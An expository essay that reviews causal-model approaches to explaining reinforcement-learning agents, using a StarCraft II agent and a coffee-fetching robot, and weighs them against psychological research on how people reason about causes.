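# Causal explanations of reinforcement-learning agents and human causal understanding

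## What is being explained, and the terms needed

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to help people understand the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Such agents play games and control robots, often well, but often nobody, including their makers, can explain a particular move. Some researchers explain these moves by building a causal model, which represents what affects what, and deriving the reasons from it. They argue that people understand the world through causes, so causal explanations should suit them. A competing view is that people explain agents by their purposes. Another is that only experiments on an agent reveal what causes its behaviour.

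*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical question about an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players put up buildings, train soldiers and attack each other. The agent builds a supply depot, which lets a player support a larger army. A spectator who expected a barracks, where soldiers train, might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead.

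The question concerns one action in one situation. Researchers also try to explain whole stretches of behaviour, or everything an agent has learned to do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by which of these they try to explain.

### What the trained network contains

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it receives a *state*, a description of the current situation. In the simplified StarCraft II game, the state consists of nine variables, including the number of supply depots and the number of barracks. The agent then picks an *action*, one of four in this game. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go well. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. The result is a *policy*, the learned rule the agent uses to choose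 an action in each state, written π(s) = a for state s and action a.

One standard training method, Q-learning, shows why a policy can be good and still explain nothing. The method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate, based on the latest step, and the old one.

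Each step is reflected only in the size of a number. Suppose that after training the supply depot scores 8.1 and the barracks 7.4. The agent builds the depot because 8.1 is more than 7.4. That explanation is correct but doesn't help the spectator, since each number combines the soldiers, battles and losses that might follow into a single sum. In all but small games, a neural network approximates these estimates, or the policy itself, so even the numbers come from a long calculation that nobody can read. The StarCraft II agent learned by a different method, but the difficulty is the same.

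Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning that the agent is neither given a model of how its environment works nor explicitly taught one. It therefore has no ready-made prediction of what building a barracks would have led to. Madumal and colleagues conclude that the policy alone cannot answer "why not?" questions, since these concern events that never happened. This is right about the consequences of an action but less clearly right about the choice itself, because a researcher can give the network an altered state, with three depots instead of one, and see whether it now picks the barracks.

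### A causal model of a coffee robot

The causal approach supplies the missing model from outside. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the StarCraft II work, introduces the idea with the example of a robot that fetches coffee for a user. Six variables, each either 0 or 1, describe the situation: whether the robot is in the right place (L), whether it is wet, whether it has an umbrella (Umb), whether it is raining, whether the robot has coffee (C) and whether the user has coffee (Usr).

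A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with equations stating how each is fixed by its causes. Rain has no equation, because nothing in the model affects it; the literature calls such variables exogenous and the rest endogenous. The one equation in the example gives the condition for a successful delivery:

Usr = C × L

The user has coffee only if the robot has coffee and is in the right place. (The paper writes the equation as C + L, but the surrounding text describes both conditions as necessary, so it should be a product.) Unlike an equation in algebra, this one only describes how the right side determines the left. If a colleague brings the user a cup, that doesn't give the robot coffee.

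*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of question that a structural causal model can answer: correlation, intervention and counterfactual. To illustrate the difference, suppose it rains on half of all days. On rainy days the robot always takes an umbrella, and the user gets coffee 40 per cent of the time because the café is crowded. On dry days the robot leaves the umbrella behind, and the user gets coffee 90 per cent of the time.

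The records show which things occur together. The user gets coffee on 40 per cent of umbrella days, or P(Usr = 1 | Umb = 1) = 0.4, and on 90 per cent of other days. This is enough to predict whether coffee will arrive, but the umbrella does not make coffee less likely to arrive. Rain is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things vary together though neither causes the other.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside so that we can see what happens as a result. For example, we could hand the robot an umbrella every morning, whatever the weather. In the model, we would replace whatever used to determine the umbrella with the constant 1 and leave everything else alone. Rain still crowds the café, but it no longer affects whether the robot has an umbrella. The chance of coffee becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. Taking the umbrella away every morning also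 gives 0.65, so the umbrella doesn't affect the chance of coffee.

A *correlational explanation*, such as one that blamed the umbrella, cites something that goes along with an outcome or an agent's action, without showing that changing it would change the outcome or action. According to the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), standard attribution methods, which score the inputs to a decision by their apparent contribution, produce correlational explanations and may miss the true causes.

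A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened on a particular occasion had something been different. Suppose that on Tuesday the robot stood at the user's desk (L = 1) with no coffee (C = 0). To work out whether the user would have had coffee if the robot had been carrying some, we keep everything else about Tuesday the same and change C to 1. The equation then gives Usr = 1, so the user would have had coffee. On Wednesday the robot had no coffee and had also broken down in the corridor (L = 0), so with the same change the user would still have had none. Nobody can check either answer by observation, since each day happens only once, and Deng and colleagues note that collecting counterfactual data is generally impossible. The accuracy of the answers therefore depends on the accuracy of the equations.

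In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, Miller (2017) matches these levels to everyday questions: "what?" questions need only association, "how?" and "what if?" questions need intervention, and "why?" questions need counterfactuals. If he is right, the spectator's "why?" question is the hardest kind to answer.

### The event, the cause and the foil

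Every explanation of this type has two parts, the event explained (the *explanandum*) and the cause cited (the *explanans*). When the user has coffee, the follow-up paper gives the actual cause as the pair "the robot has coffee and is in the right place". This literature takes its formal definition of an actual cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. As Miller summarises it, that definition is stricter, because an actual cause may contain nothing superfluous. The user would have no coffee if the robot had none, so the robot's having coffee is an actual cause by itself, and so is its location. Madumal and colleagues define an explanation as the causes that the person does not already know, so a user who can see the robot at the desk needs to hear only about the coffee.

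The equation explains why the user has coffee, but not why the robot bought it. Explaining the purchase would require adding a purpose (the robot bought coffee in order to deliver it) or finding out what in the robot's policy produced the purchase. The spectator is also asking about an action, so a model of how depots and barracks affect the game is at best part of the answer.

"Why a supply depot and not a barracks?" is a *contrastive question*, one of the form "why this action instead of that one?". The rejected alternative, the barracks, is the *foil*. Miller argues that people's why-questions nearly always have a foil, even if unspoken, and that the foil determines what counts as an answer. In his example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she did not switch on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to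 do either. Similarly, "to win the game" does not answer the spectator's question, since it is a reason to build either a supply depot or a barracks.

A good answer cites a difference between what happened and the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes this requirement, called the difference condition, from the philosopher Peter Lipton. It makes explaining easier, because the explainer can leave out causes common to both cases. Miller also reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions come from plain curiosity and have no foil. The spectator's question has a foil, and it came from surprise, which *Contrastive Explanation* describes as the usual source of such questions.

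Foils and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. The foil is a different outcome, here building a barracks. The counterfactual used in the explanation changes a possible cause, for instance by supposing that the agent already had enough depots.

### How researchers measure success

Most studies of whether an explanation works for people use some version of three measures. The StarCraft II study adopted the versions in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018).

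*Task prediction* is a test of understanding in which a person says what the agent will do next. In the StarCraft II study, participants watched a ten-second clip and chose the agent's next action from a short list that included "I don't know". Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people how confident they are and why they chose their answer, which seems wise because a right answer can come from luck or from having watched the game closely. Madumal and colleagues use the same name for a computer test, without participants, in which the causal model predicts the action. This test checks whether the model is accurate enough to be worth showing to people.

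The *explanation satisfaction scale* asks people to rate statements from 1 to 5, for example that the explanation has sufficient detail or seems complete. By definition, it measures how well users *feel* they understand. There is little evidence that it separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation, some written to be good and others to be sparse, partly irrelevant and partly wrong. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, only marginally significant. Because the bad explanations were sparse as well as wrong, the test cannot show that a detailed, fluent but false explanation would score badly. The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), acknowledges that people may report satisfaction when their understanding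 is piecemeal or flawed.

People use the *trust scale* to rate whether the system is, among other things, predictable, reliable and safe to rely on. Hoffman and colleagues intend it for people with considerable experience of the system. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* does not use it because the participants had spent only 20 minutes with the agent. A high score is not always desirable, because Hoffman and colleagues want *appropriate* trust, which includes distrust where the system deserves it.

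They hypothesize that satisfying explanations improve people's understanding of the system, and that better understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. But they also cite a case in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior any better.

### Three meanings of "matching human understanding"

Madumal and colleagues find it plausible that explanation models should mimic the way people explain things. Much of the case for causal explanations rests on such a match, and "match" can mean three different things.

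An explanation has good **form** if, like people's own explanations, it is short, cites a cause and answers the contrast in the question. It can still be false. For example, "The user has no coffee because the robot took an umbrella" has excellent form, even if the umbrella had no effect on the coffee.

An explanation can match a listener's causal understanding in **content**, meaning that it agrees with what the listener already believes about causes. A StarCraft player who thinks that depots make larger armies possible will accept an explanation that the agent built a depot to support a larger army. Researchers can test for this agreement by asking people which of several explanations best fits their beliefs, a method listed in *Measures for explainable AI*. But the listener's beliefs may be wrong, or they may be right about the game but wrong about the agent.

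**Prediction.** The explanation lets the listener say what the agent will do. Task prediction tests this directly. A questionnaire does not, even when it mentions prediction. For example, one item in *CausalXRL* (2026), a recent causal method, asks people whether they *feel* they can anticipate the agents' next moves. Successful prediction also doesn't require a causal explanation. Someone who has noticed the umbrella can predict the coffee quite well, but the prediction can fail if somebody hands the robot an umbrella on a dry day.

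None of these makes an explanation *faithful*, meaning that it names what actually produced the agent's behaviour. Miller similarly distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows why a decision was good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. An answer to the spectator could contrast the depot with the barracks, agree with everything experienced players believe and help people guess the next move, while the network was responding to some other feature of the game that happened to vary with the number of depots.

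## The argument that people think in causal models

The case for explaining agents with causal models comes mostly from psychology. Madumal and colleagues give it in the opening paragraphs of their StarCraft II paper, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives it again. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People represent the world in terms of causes and effects. Both papers credit this to the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman and his book *Causal Models* (2005).
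2. People explain an event by citing its causes, and they identify causes by comparing what happened with what did not. Here the papers draw on the social psychologist Denis Hilton and on Halpern and Pearl.
3. Explanations work best in the form that people already use. This comes from Miller, and from Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who study how people explain the actions of humans and robots.
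4. Therefore, researchers should explain agents with causal models.

Neither paper claims this is more than plausible. That caution seems right, because nearly all the evidence for the premises comes from people reasoning about other things, such as colliding balls, coughs and forest fires.

### Evidence that people reason about causes

Decades of experiments support the first premise. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) lists some of the findings. People notice which way a causal arrow points, allow for alternative causes when they learn, and use the timing of events to work out which caused which. They also know that intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. In the coffee example, rain and umbrellas always occur together, but nobody would expect handing the robot an umbrella to make it rain. A person who had learned only that the two occur together would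 have no reason to rule this out.

Some psychologists think that simpler processes may explain much of people's causal reasoning. Le Pelley, Griffiths and Beesley, in *Associative accounts of causal cognition*, accept that people can describe causal mechanisms and make predictions from them, but explore accounts of causal learning based on associations between events. Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, find that formal causal networks capture features of people's thinking that association alone does not, but that people's judgments also show an associative bias.

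People seem able to tell causes from things that merely occur with them. The phrase "causal model" suggests something stronger, that people have a set of variables and arrows in their minds and calculate answers from it. The evidence for this stronger claim is much more mixed.

### Comparing what happened with what did not

The best evidence for the second premise comes from animated clips of colliding balls. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, showed people clips in which ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. Their theory is that people decide whether A caused the outcome by imagining the same scene without A. The strength of a person's belief that A made the difference is then

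P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A))

Here S is everything that happened in the clip, e is the outcome, and e′ is the outcome of replaying the scene without A. The formula gives the probability that the outcome would have been different.

In a preliminary study, 41 people judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A, and another 41 rated how much A had caused or prevented the outcome. Across 18 clips, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96. This correlation is impressive but not decisive, because the clips also differed in what visibly happened, and both groups might have based their answers on that.

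The next experiment removed this possibility. Eighty-two people watched clips that included matched pairs, in which the balls moved the same way. In one clip of a pair, a brick blocked the path B would have taken without A, so B needed the collision to get through the gate. In the other, the brick stood elsewhere and B would have gone through anyway. People rated A as much more of a cause in the first clip than in the second. Results were similar for other pairs, in which a teleport that B never entered was on in one clip and off in the other. A theory based only on what happened, such as the force that passed from A to B, would have to predict the same rating for both clips in a pair.

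To predict the ratings, the researchers simulated each scene 1,000 times without ball A, changing B's direction slightly at each moment to imitate people's uncertainty. In one close case, B went in 572 times. The simulations correlated at 0.96 with people's answers about what would have happened and at 0.92 with their causal ratings. Among people who answered the what-if questions first, those answers correlated with the causal ratings at 0.99. That figure may be inflated, because the questions drew attention to the missing ball and the researchers then showed what would have happened without it. But among people who gave their causal ratings first, the correlation was still 0.92.

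Gerstenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chang (2009), in which a toy train knocks down a house of cards. Sometimes a person pushed the train, and sometimes the person only opened a gate that would have stopped it. Participants rated the person's action as equally causal in both cases, but gave lower ratings when a second train would have knocked the cards down anyway. Earlier experiments by Shultz (1982) had suggested the opposite, that a plausible mechanism matters more than dependence. Gerstenberg and colleagues think people care both about whether something made a difference to the outcome and about how the outcome came about.

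The simple comparison fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce an event. Suppose Billy and Suzy throw stones that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either stone alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under this test. Most people would say that both stones broke it. Halpern and Pearl deal with this by letting the test change other circumstances too. If Billy had missed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

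The follow-up paper cites Halpern and Pearl for the psychological claim that explanations are innately causal. But Halpern and Pearl give a formal definition, and theorists adjust such definitions until they agree with intuition. That agreement is therefore weak evidence about how people think, and the ball experiments are much better evidence.

Two further experiments are relevant to the spectator, who asks "why?" after the event. In *What would have happened?*, a block in front of the gate sometimes moved during the clip, so that a forecast (would B go through if A weren't there?) could differ from a counterfactual (would B have gone through if A hadn't been there?). Forecasts alone did not account for people's causal judgments.

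It is less clear how far this carries over to agents. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) says that to simulate a counterfactual, people need a mental model of the world that can generate events, the ability to intervene on it, and the capacity to work out the consequences. Most people have a usable model of colliding balls, but a newcomer to StarCraft II has no such model of the game, and even an expert has none of the agent's neural network. People's simulations also get worse as scenes get busier. When Gerstenberg and colleagues used three balls, the best-fitting simulation needed about twice as much random error as before and matched people's what-if answers less well, at 0.86.

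The simulation that fits people so well is a physics program from which the researchers delete a ball, not a structural causal model of the kind built for agents. The experiments are good evidence that people compare what happened with what would have happened, but not that people use variables and arrows to do it.

The follow-up paper did collect people's own explanations of a StarCraft II agent, 240 of them from 30 people. The participants mentioned causes, but they most often mentioned a future action that depended on the present one, such as training soldiers to attack later. The paper connects this with Hilton's work on *opportunity chains*, in which one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, a storm leaves water that turns to ice, and the next day somebody slips on it. This somewhat supports the premise in the right setting, but the participants had just predicted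 the agent's next action on the same page, which may be why they wrote about future actions. A third of them had also read causal explanations beforehand.

### Whether a familiar form works best

The third premise has the least direct support. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, credit Miller with popularising the idea and note a common finding that people prefer explanations that resemble human reasoning. But people can prefer an explanation without understanding the system any better.

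They also describe a more useful experiment, by Celar and Byrne. Participants saw a program decide whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read a counterfactual explanation (with three units, the person would have been under the limit), some a causal one (five units put the person over the limit), and some none. Participants found the counterfactual explanation more satisfying than the causal one. Gyevnar and colleagues add that counterfactual explanations are also better at helping people predict what a system will do.

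So the form of an explanation can matter even when the facts behind it are the same. But both explanations concerned causes, so the comparison can't show that causal explanations work better than other kinds. The program also followed a very simple rule, and Gyevnar and colleagues question whether the advantage would extend to something as complicated as a self-driving car.

A further difficulty is that people already explain things in several ways, so the advice to explain as people do doesn't pick out one design. Byrne's (2016) review of research on counterfactual thought describes how people spontaneously imagine that the past had gone differently. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, when people do this they tend to change something that somebody could have controlled. After a car crash, for example, they might imagine that the victim had driven home another way. When people name the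 cause of the same crash, they tend to choose something that directly varies with crashes, such as a drunk driver. People also explain what agents do by citing the agents' goals, which is the starting point of a rival view.

### Breaking the rules of causal networks

Formal causal networks obey strict rules about which variables carry information about others. In one chain in the StarCraft II model, supply depots make a larger army possible, and a larger army destroys more enemy units. If depots affect the destruction only through the army, someone who already knows the army's size learns nothing more about the destruction by counting depots. This is an instance of the *Markov condition*. People routinely violate it, and Rehder counts more than a dozen studies in which they do.

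Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, tested 51 students under conditions that favoured accurate answers. The students saw a diagram of a chain, X → Y → Z, whose variables were bodily measurements that could be high or low. They then looked through 32 cases one at a time and were paid for accurate answers. X was high in 9 of the 12 cases where Y and Z were both high, and in 3 of the 4 where Y was high and Z was low. Both proportions are 75 per cent, so Z is irrelevant to X once Y is known. The students' average answers, however, were 78 per cent when Z was high and 59 per cent when it was low. Over the whole experiment, 44 of the 51 students showed a difference in this direction.

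The students did no better at *explaining away*, the principle that evidence for one cause of an effect makes another cause less likely. If a coughing patient turns out to have asthma, there is less reason to suspect flu. The students also saw data in which two variables separately caused a third. When the effect was present, the probability of one cause was 100 per cent if the other cause was absent and 60 per cent if the other cause was present. The students' average answers were 69 and 70 per cent.

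The error doesn't depend on a diagram or a description. In *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, Derringer and Rottman (2018) showed 230 people fictional microbes without saying how, or whether, the microbes' features were related. For data that fitted a chain, the right answers were 83 and 80 per cent, but people gave 75 and 52.

Describing a causal network to people may make their errors worse, however. Derringer and Rottman report that when Rehder and Waldmann compared ways of learning, people who learned only from cases made the smallest errors. This is a concern for causal explanations, which describe causes to people. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* notes that the violations occur however people learn about a network. It also lists a third standard error, a tendency to draw conclusions that are too weak.

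Rehder thinks people make these mistakes because they consider too few possibilities. In his account, they imagine perhaps a dozen states of the system, beginning with the obvious ones in which everything is present or everything is absent. This makes the variables seem more strongly correlated than they are. If people imagined enough states, the same procedure would give the right answers.

He tested this on 112 students, using a network in which one variable affects another by two routes. When every link was positive, irrelevant information shifted people's answers by an average of 9.6 points out of 100. He then made one link negative, so that no state fitted all the links and there was no obvious place to start. The shift fell to 2.5 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

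These findings weaken the argument if its first premise means that people think in *formal* causal models. They imply that a structural causal model does not exactly match how people think, and that people may draw incorrect conclusions from a correct graph. The errors about chains are fairly modest. Derringer and Rottman put them at 0 to 21 percentage points in earlier studies, whereas some judgments about explaining away fell 30 or 40 points short.

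The failure to explain away also seems more serious for explanations of agents. Suppose a spectator suspects that the agent built a depot either because it had too few or because it builds one every few minutes regardless. Learning that it had too few should make the habit seem less likely, but judging by these results, the spectator may go on believing both. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments was judging an agent.

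These errors are compatible with the premise if it means only that people think about causes. Someone who overestimates the link between depots and destruction is still thinking about causes, and Rehder attributes the errors to shortcuts in causal reasoning.

### Choosing one cause out of many

A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen and dry wood, but people say the lightning caused it. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, point out that somebody could know everything about how the fire started and still have no view about which factor was *the* cause. They treat selecting *the* cause as a separate step that begins after people have sorted causes from non-causes, so people would already have ruled out the umbrella in the coffee example.

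In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) found that people's preference for abnormal causes, which psychologists had long thought was general, depends on how the causes combine. People favour the abnormal cause when the outcome needs both causes, but give it less credit when either would have been enough. They call this second effect "abnormal deflation".

*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard. Two balls each had to pass a barrier to reach a third ball in front of a gate. One barrier let balls through 80 per cent of the time, and the other let them through 20 per cent of the time. People learned the odds from ten clips and then saw both balls get through. They chose the ball that had been unlikely to pass its barrier as the cause when the third ball needed both hits to go through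 the gate, but chose the likely one when a single hit was enough.

Quillien and Lucas offer a single rule that produces both patterns. People imagine various ways things could have gone, and they choose the cause that correlates most strongly with the effect across them. In their example, a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. The chance of a green ball from the first box is 0.1, and the chance of a blue ball from the second is 0.4. The player draws both colours and wins.

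Suppose first that winning requires both colours, so the chance of winning is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If people imagine rounds at their true odds, the correlation between drawing green and winning is

(0.04 − 0.1 × 0.04) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.61

The numerator is the chance of drawing green and winning, minus what that chance would be if the two were unrelated. The denominator scales the result so that it cannot exceed 1. The same calculation for blue gives 0.25, so the theory predicts that people will say the rare green ball caused the win. If either colour is enough to win, the correlations become 0.36 for green and 0.88 for blue, and the theory predicts that people will name the common blue ball instead. Quillien and Lucas think people imagine rounds that stay closer to the real one. Calculating the correlations over those rounds changes the figures but not their order.

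Unlike the correlation that misleads people about the umbrella, this one is measured across possibilities generated by a causal model and compares only factors already known to be causes.

Researchers still disagree about the details. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) ran studies with 1,000 and 3,000 people and found that the effect of one factor's abnormality on causal judgments depends on whether the other factor is also abnormal. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a new model, the Exogenous Sampler, on a realistic situation with both immediate and remote causes. The new model did as well as the leading models, but all of them had shortcomings.

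None of this weakens the argument much, because a causal model can still supply the list of causes, from which the explanation should name only one or two. But the program has to choose them roughly as a person would, because listeners infer a lot from the choice. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of a student who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, but is good at only one. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, listeners infer that anatomy was her weak subject.

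Their experiments supported this. Given an explanation, people who knew how the causes combined could infer which cause was normal or abnormal, and people who knew which cause was normal or abnormal could infer how the causes combined. Similarly, a spectator who hears that the agent built a depot "because it had only one" may conclude that having one depot is unusual at that stage of the game. If the program chose that cause by a different rule from the one people use, this conclusion may be false even though the explanation is true.

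### From causal thinking to a particular graph

Even if people look for causes, compare what happened with the alternatives and do best with explanations that do the same, a spectator may not already hold the particular graph behind an explanation, or be able to read it. Similarly, fluent speakers of a language can't usually read a linguist's diagram of a sentence.

Madumal and colleagues chose the variables and arrows in the StarCraft II graph by hand, and training supplied the equations. They argue that the direction of a cause is much easier to specify than a full model of the game, and that it can be tested with data. That may be true for the researchers, but their participants rated their own experience of StarCraft at about 2 out of 5 on average. These participants saw part of the graph as a figure beside each written explanation. The study didn't test which causal links they already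 believed in or whether they understood the figure. Experienced players might have had a different problem, because players often think in terms of plans, such as attacking early, which a count of depots and barracks does not capture.

Asking people whether they understood the graph would not have settled the question, because people tend to overestimate their understanding of how things work, and causal diagrams sometimes lead them to worse decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues make the same complaint about research on causal explanation in general, writing that most of it lacks "a robust human-centered motivation for the particular causal framework".

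Defenders of causal models can reasonably reply that an explanation should add to what the listener knows. Under Madumal and colleagues' definition, a graph that exactly matched the listener's beliefs would leave nothing to explain. People can also learn new causal structure quickly. In the second experiment by Kirfel and colleagues, people inferred how two causes combined from a one-sentence explanation and a little background.

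This answers the objection that the listener doesn't already have the graph in mind. But it also weakens the original argument, because psychology now supports only the claim that people can learn from causal statements. Whether a particular graph is worth learning depends on whether it is true, and the fact that people think causally is not evidence that it is.

To act on the reply, a program would also need some idea of what the listener already believes. Madumal and colleagues assume no knowledge of those beliefs and leave the problem to future work, so a novice and an expert who ask the same question get the same answer. Their example answer about the supply depot mentions the number of depots and the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings, but leaves out the army that connects the two. An expert can fill in that link, but a novice may not be able to.

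## How a causal model answers why and why not

The graph used for the answer about the supply depot is part of an *action influence model*, a structural causal model whose arrows are labeled with the agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues added these labels because many effects depend on what the agent does. For example, barracks make the army larger only when the agent trains soldiers in them. The labels let a program start from any action, follow the arrows to the agent's rewards and turn that path into an answer.

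### Arrows that carry actions

The StarCraft II model has nine variables: the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers; the soldiers' health and location; the enemy's location; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The agent can build a supply depot, build a barracks, train soldiers or attack.

The arrow from workers to depots is labeled with the action "build a supply depot", because workers build the depots. The arrows from depots and barracks to soldiers are both labeled "train soldiers", and all arrows into destroyed units and destroyed buildings are labeled "attack". Destroyed units and destroyed buildings have no outgoing arrows, so the model treats them as *reward variables*, which represent the agent's goals.

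Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The equation for the number of soldiers when the agent trains more has the form

soldiers = F(depots, barracks)

This equation applies only to steps in which the agent trains soldiers. To find F, Madumal and colleagues recorded the state, action, reward and next state at every step while the agent was learning. They then fit the equations to random batches of these records by regression, which finds the function that best predicts the next value. A step in which the agent built a depot updated only the equation for depots. They tried linear regression, decision trees and neural networks, and even the slowest took only a few seconds to fit.

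Regression finds only which variables change together, so the causal part of the model comes entirely from the hand-drawn arrows. If the graph leaves out a common cause, the equations can be wrong. For instance, a player needs money for both workers and depots, but money is not one of the nine variables, so the equation that predicts depots from workers may partly reflect how much money the agent had.

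### From arrows to an answer

To answer "why this action?", the program sets every variable to its current value. It then starts at the variable that the action changes directly and follows the arrows until they run out. The *complete explanation* lists every variable along the way. For building a supply depot, the chain is

depots → soldiers → destroyed units and destroyed buildings

In a large graph, such a list could overwhelm the listener. The program therefore gives a *minimally complete explanation*, which includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables, and the variables immediately before the rewards. If a chain ran from workers to money, then to depots, soldiers and destroyed units, the answer to "why train a worker?" would mention workers, soldiers and destroyed units but not money or depots. In the StarCraft II graph, the chain from depots is so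 short that the complete and minimally complete explanations are the same.

Madumal and colleagues keep the end of the chain because of work by the psychologists McClure and Hilton on the importance of goals in explaining actions. They keep the beginning because it gives the immediate reason. This rule depends only on a variable's position in the chain, but the experiments on causal selection suggest that people also care about how unusual a cause was.

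To answer "why not that action?", the program builds two minimally complete explanations, one for the action the agent took and one for the foil, the action in the question. The explanation of the foil uses values from an imagined state instead of the current one. Following Lipton's difference condition, the *contrastive explanation* then keeps only the reward variables and the variables whose values differ between the two states.

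### The supply depot, step by step

In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and the spectator asks why it did not build a barracks.

The chain for the depot runs from depots through soldiers to destroyed units and buildings, which are the rewards. The chain for the barracks starts from barracks and then follows the same path. The program then produces the imagined state and compares it with the real one. The only difference is that the imagined state has 3 depots and the real one has 1.

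A template turns this into a sentence. The program prints that it is "more desirable to do action build supply depot" in order "to have more Supply Depots", because "the goal is to have more Destroyed Units" and destroyed buildings.

The sentence leaves out the most useful part of the calculation. It replaces the numbers 1 and 3 with the word "more", and wanting more depots barely explains why the agent builds one. The goal doesn't help either, because the chain for the barracks ends in the same goal. The sentence omits the soldiers because there are 22 of them in both states. A better template could fix some of this. For example, "The agent has only 1 depot and needs 3" would at least tell the spectator something new, if it is true.

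### Is the imagined state a counterfactual?

It is unclear where the 3 comes from, because the paper describes the imagined state inconsistently. According to the formal definition, the program keeps the variables that come before the foil action at their current values and uses the equations to simulate those that come after it. Building a barracks should then raise the number of barracks above 2 and leave the number of depots at 1, but the example keeps the barracks at 2 and raises the number of depots.

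The paper also informally describes the imagined state as the best conditions for choosing the foil. By that description, the agent would build a barracks if it already had 3 depots, which fits the example and is a sensible answer. But finding such a state requires a rule for what the agent would choose in it, and the equations cover only how each action affects the game. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* instead takes its imagined states from a decision tree that imitates the agent.

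Neither version is a counterfactual in the full structural sense. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, defines a counterfactual by a three-step procedure. The first step, *abduction*, infers the unobserved influences from what actually happened. The second, *action*, changes the variable in question by an intervention. The third, *prediction*, reruns the equations with the same unobserved influences.

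To see what abduction adds, suppose that an attack destroys about one enemy unit for every two soldiers:

destroyed = 0.5 × soldiers + U

Here U stands for everything the model leaves out, such as whether the enemy's best troops were away. An attack with 22 soldiers should destroy 11 units. If it actually destroys 14, then U was 3. If the attack had used 30 soldiers instead, the full counterfactual keeps U at 3 and gives 15 + 3 = 18 units destroyed, while a forecast that ignores what happened gives 15.

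This is harder when an agent acts in an uncertain environment over many steps. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that knowing the probability of each next state after each action is enough for forecasts but not for counterfactuals. They therefore add a noise term, like U above, and infer it from what happened. When there is a fixed list of possible states, several answers can still remain, because different kinds of noise can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. To choose among them, they assume, roughly, that the same outcome would still have happened unless the alternative action made some other outcome relatively more likely.

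The action influence model has no abduction step. Madumal and colleagues set every state variable to its current value, which, they say, makes the exogenous variables irrelevant. If the program simulates forward from there, it produces a forecast. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) compares the two kinds of prediction for self-driving cars:

counterfactual: P(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺)

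forecast: P(Y | H, a′)

H is what happened before the choice, F⁺ is what happened after it, a′ is the alternative action, and Y is the outcome. The forecast does not use F⁺.

The missing step matters if the spectator wants to know how a particular battle would have gone with more barracks, but it matters less for explaining why the agent chose the depot. The agent chose before the battle, so its luck in the battle cannot have been among its reasons, and a good forecast from the current state may be the more relevant comparison. The bigger problem is that the 3 depots in the example are not a forecast of what building a barracks would do.

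### Predicting the agent's next action

In Madumal and colleagues' computer version of task prediction, the program predicts the next value of each variable from the current state, finds the variable that would change most, and outputs the action attached to that variable's equation. They reason that a well-trained agent will take the action with the biggest impact.

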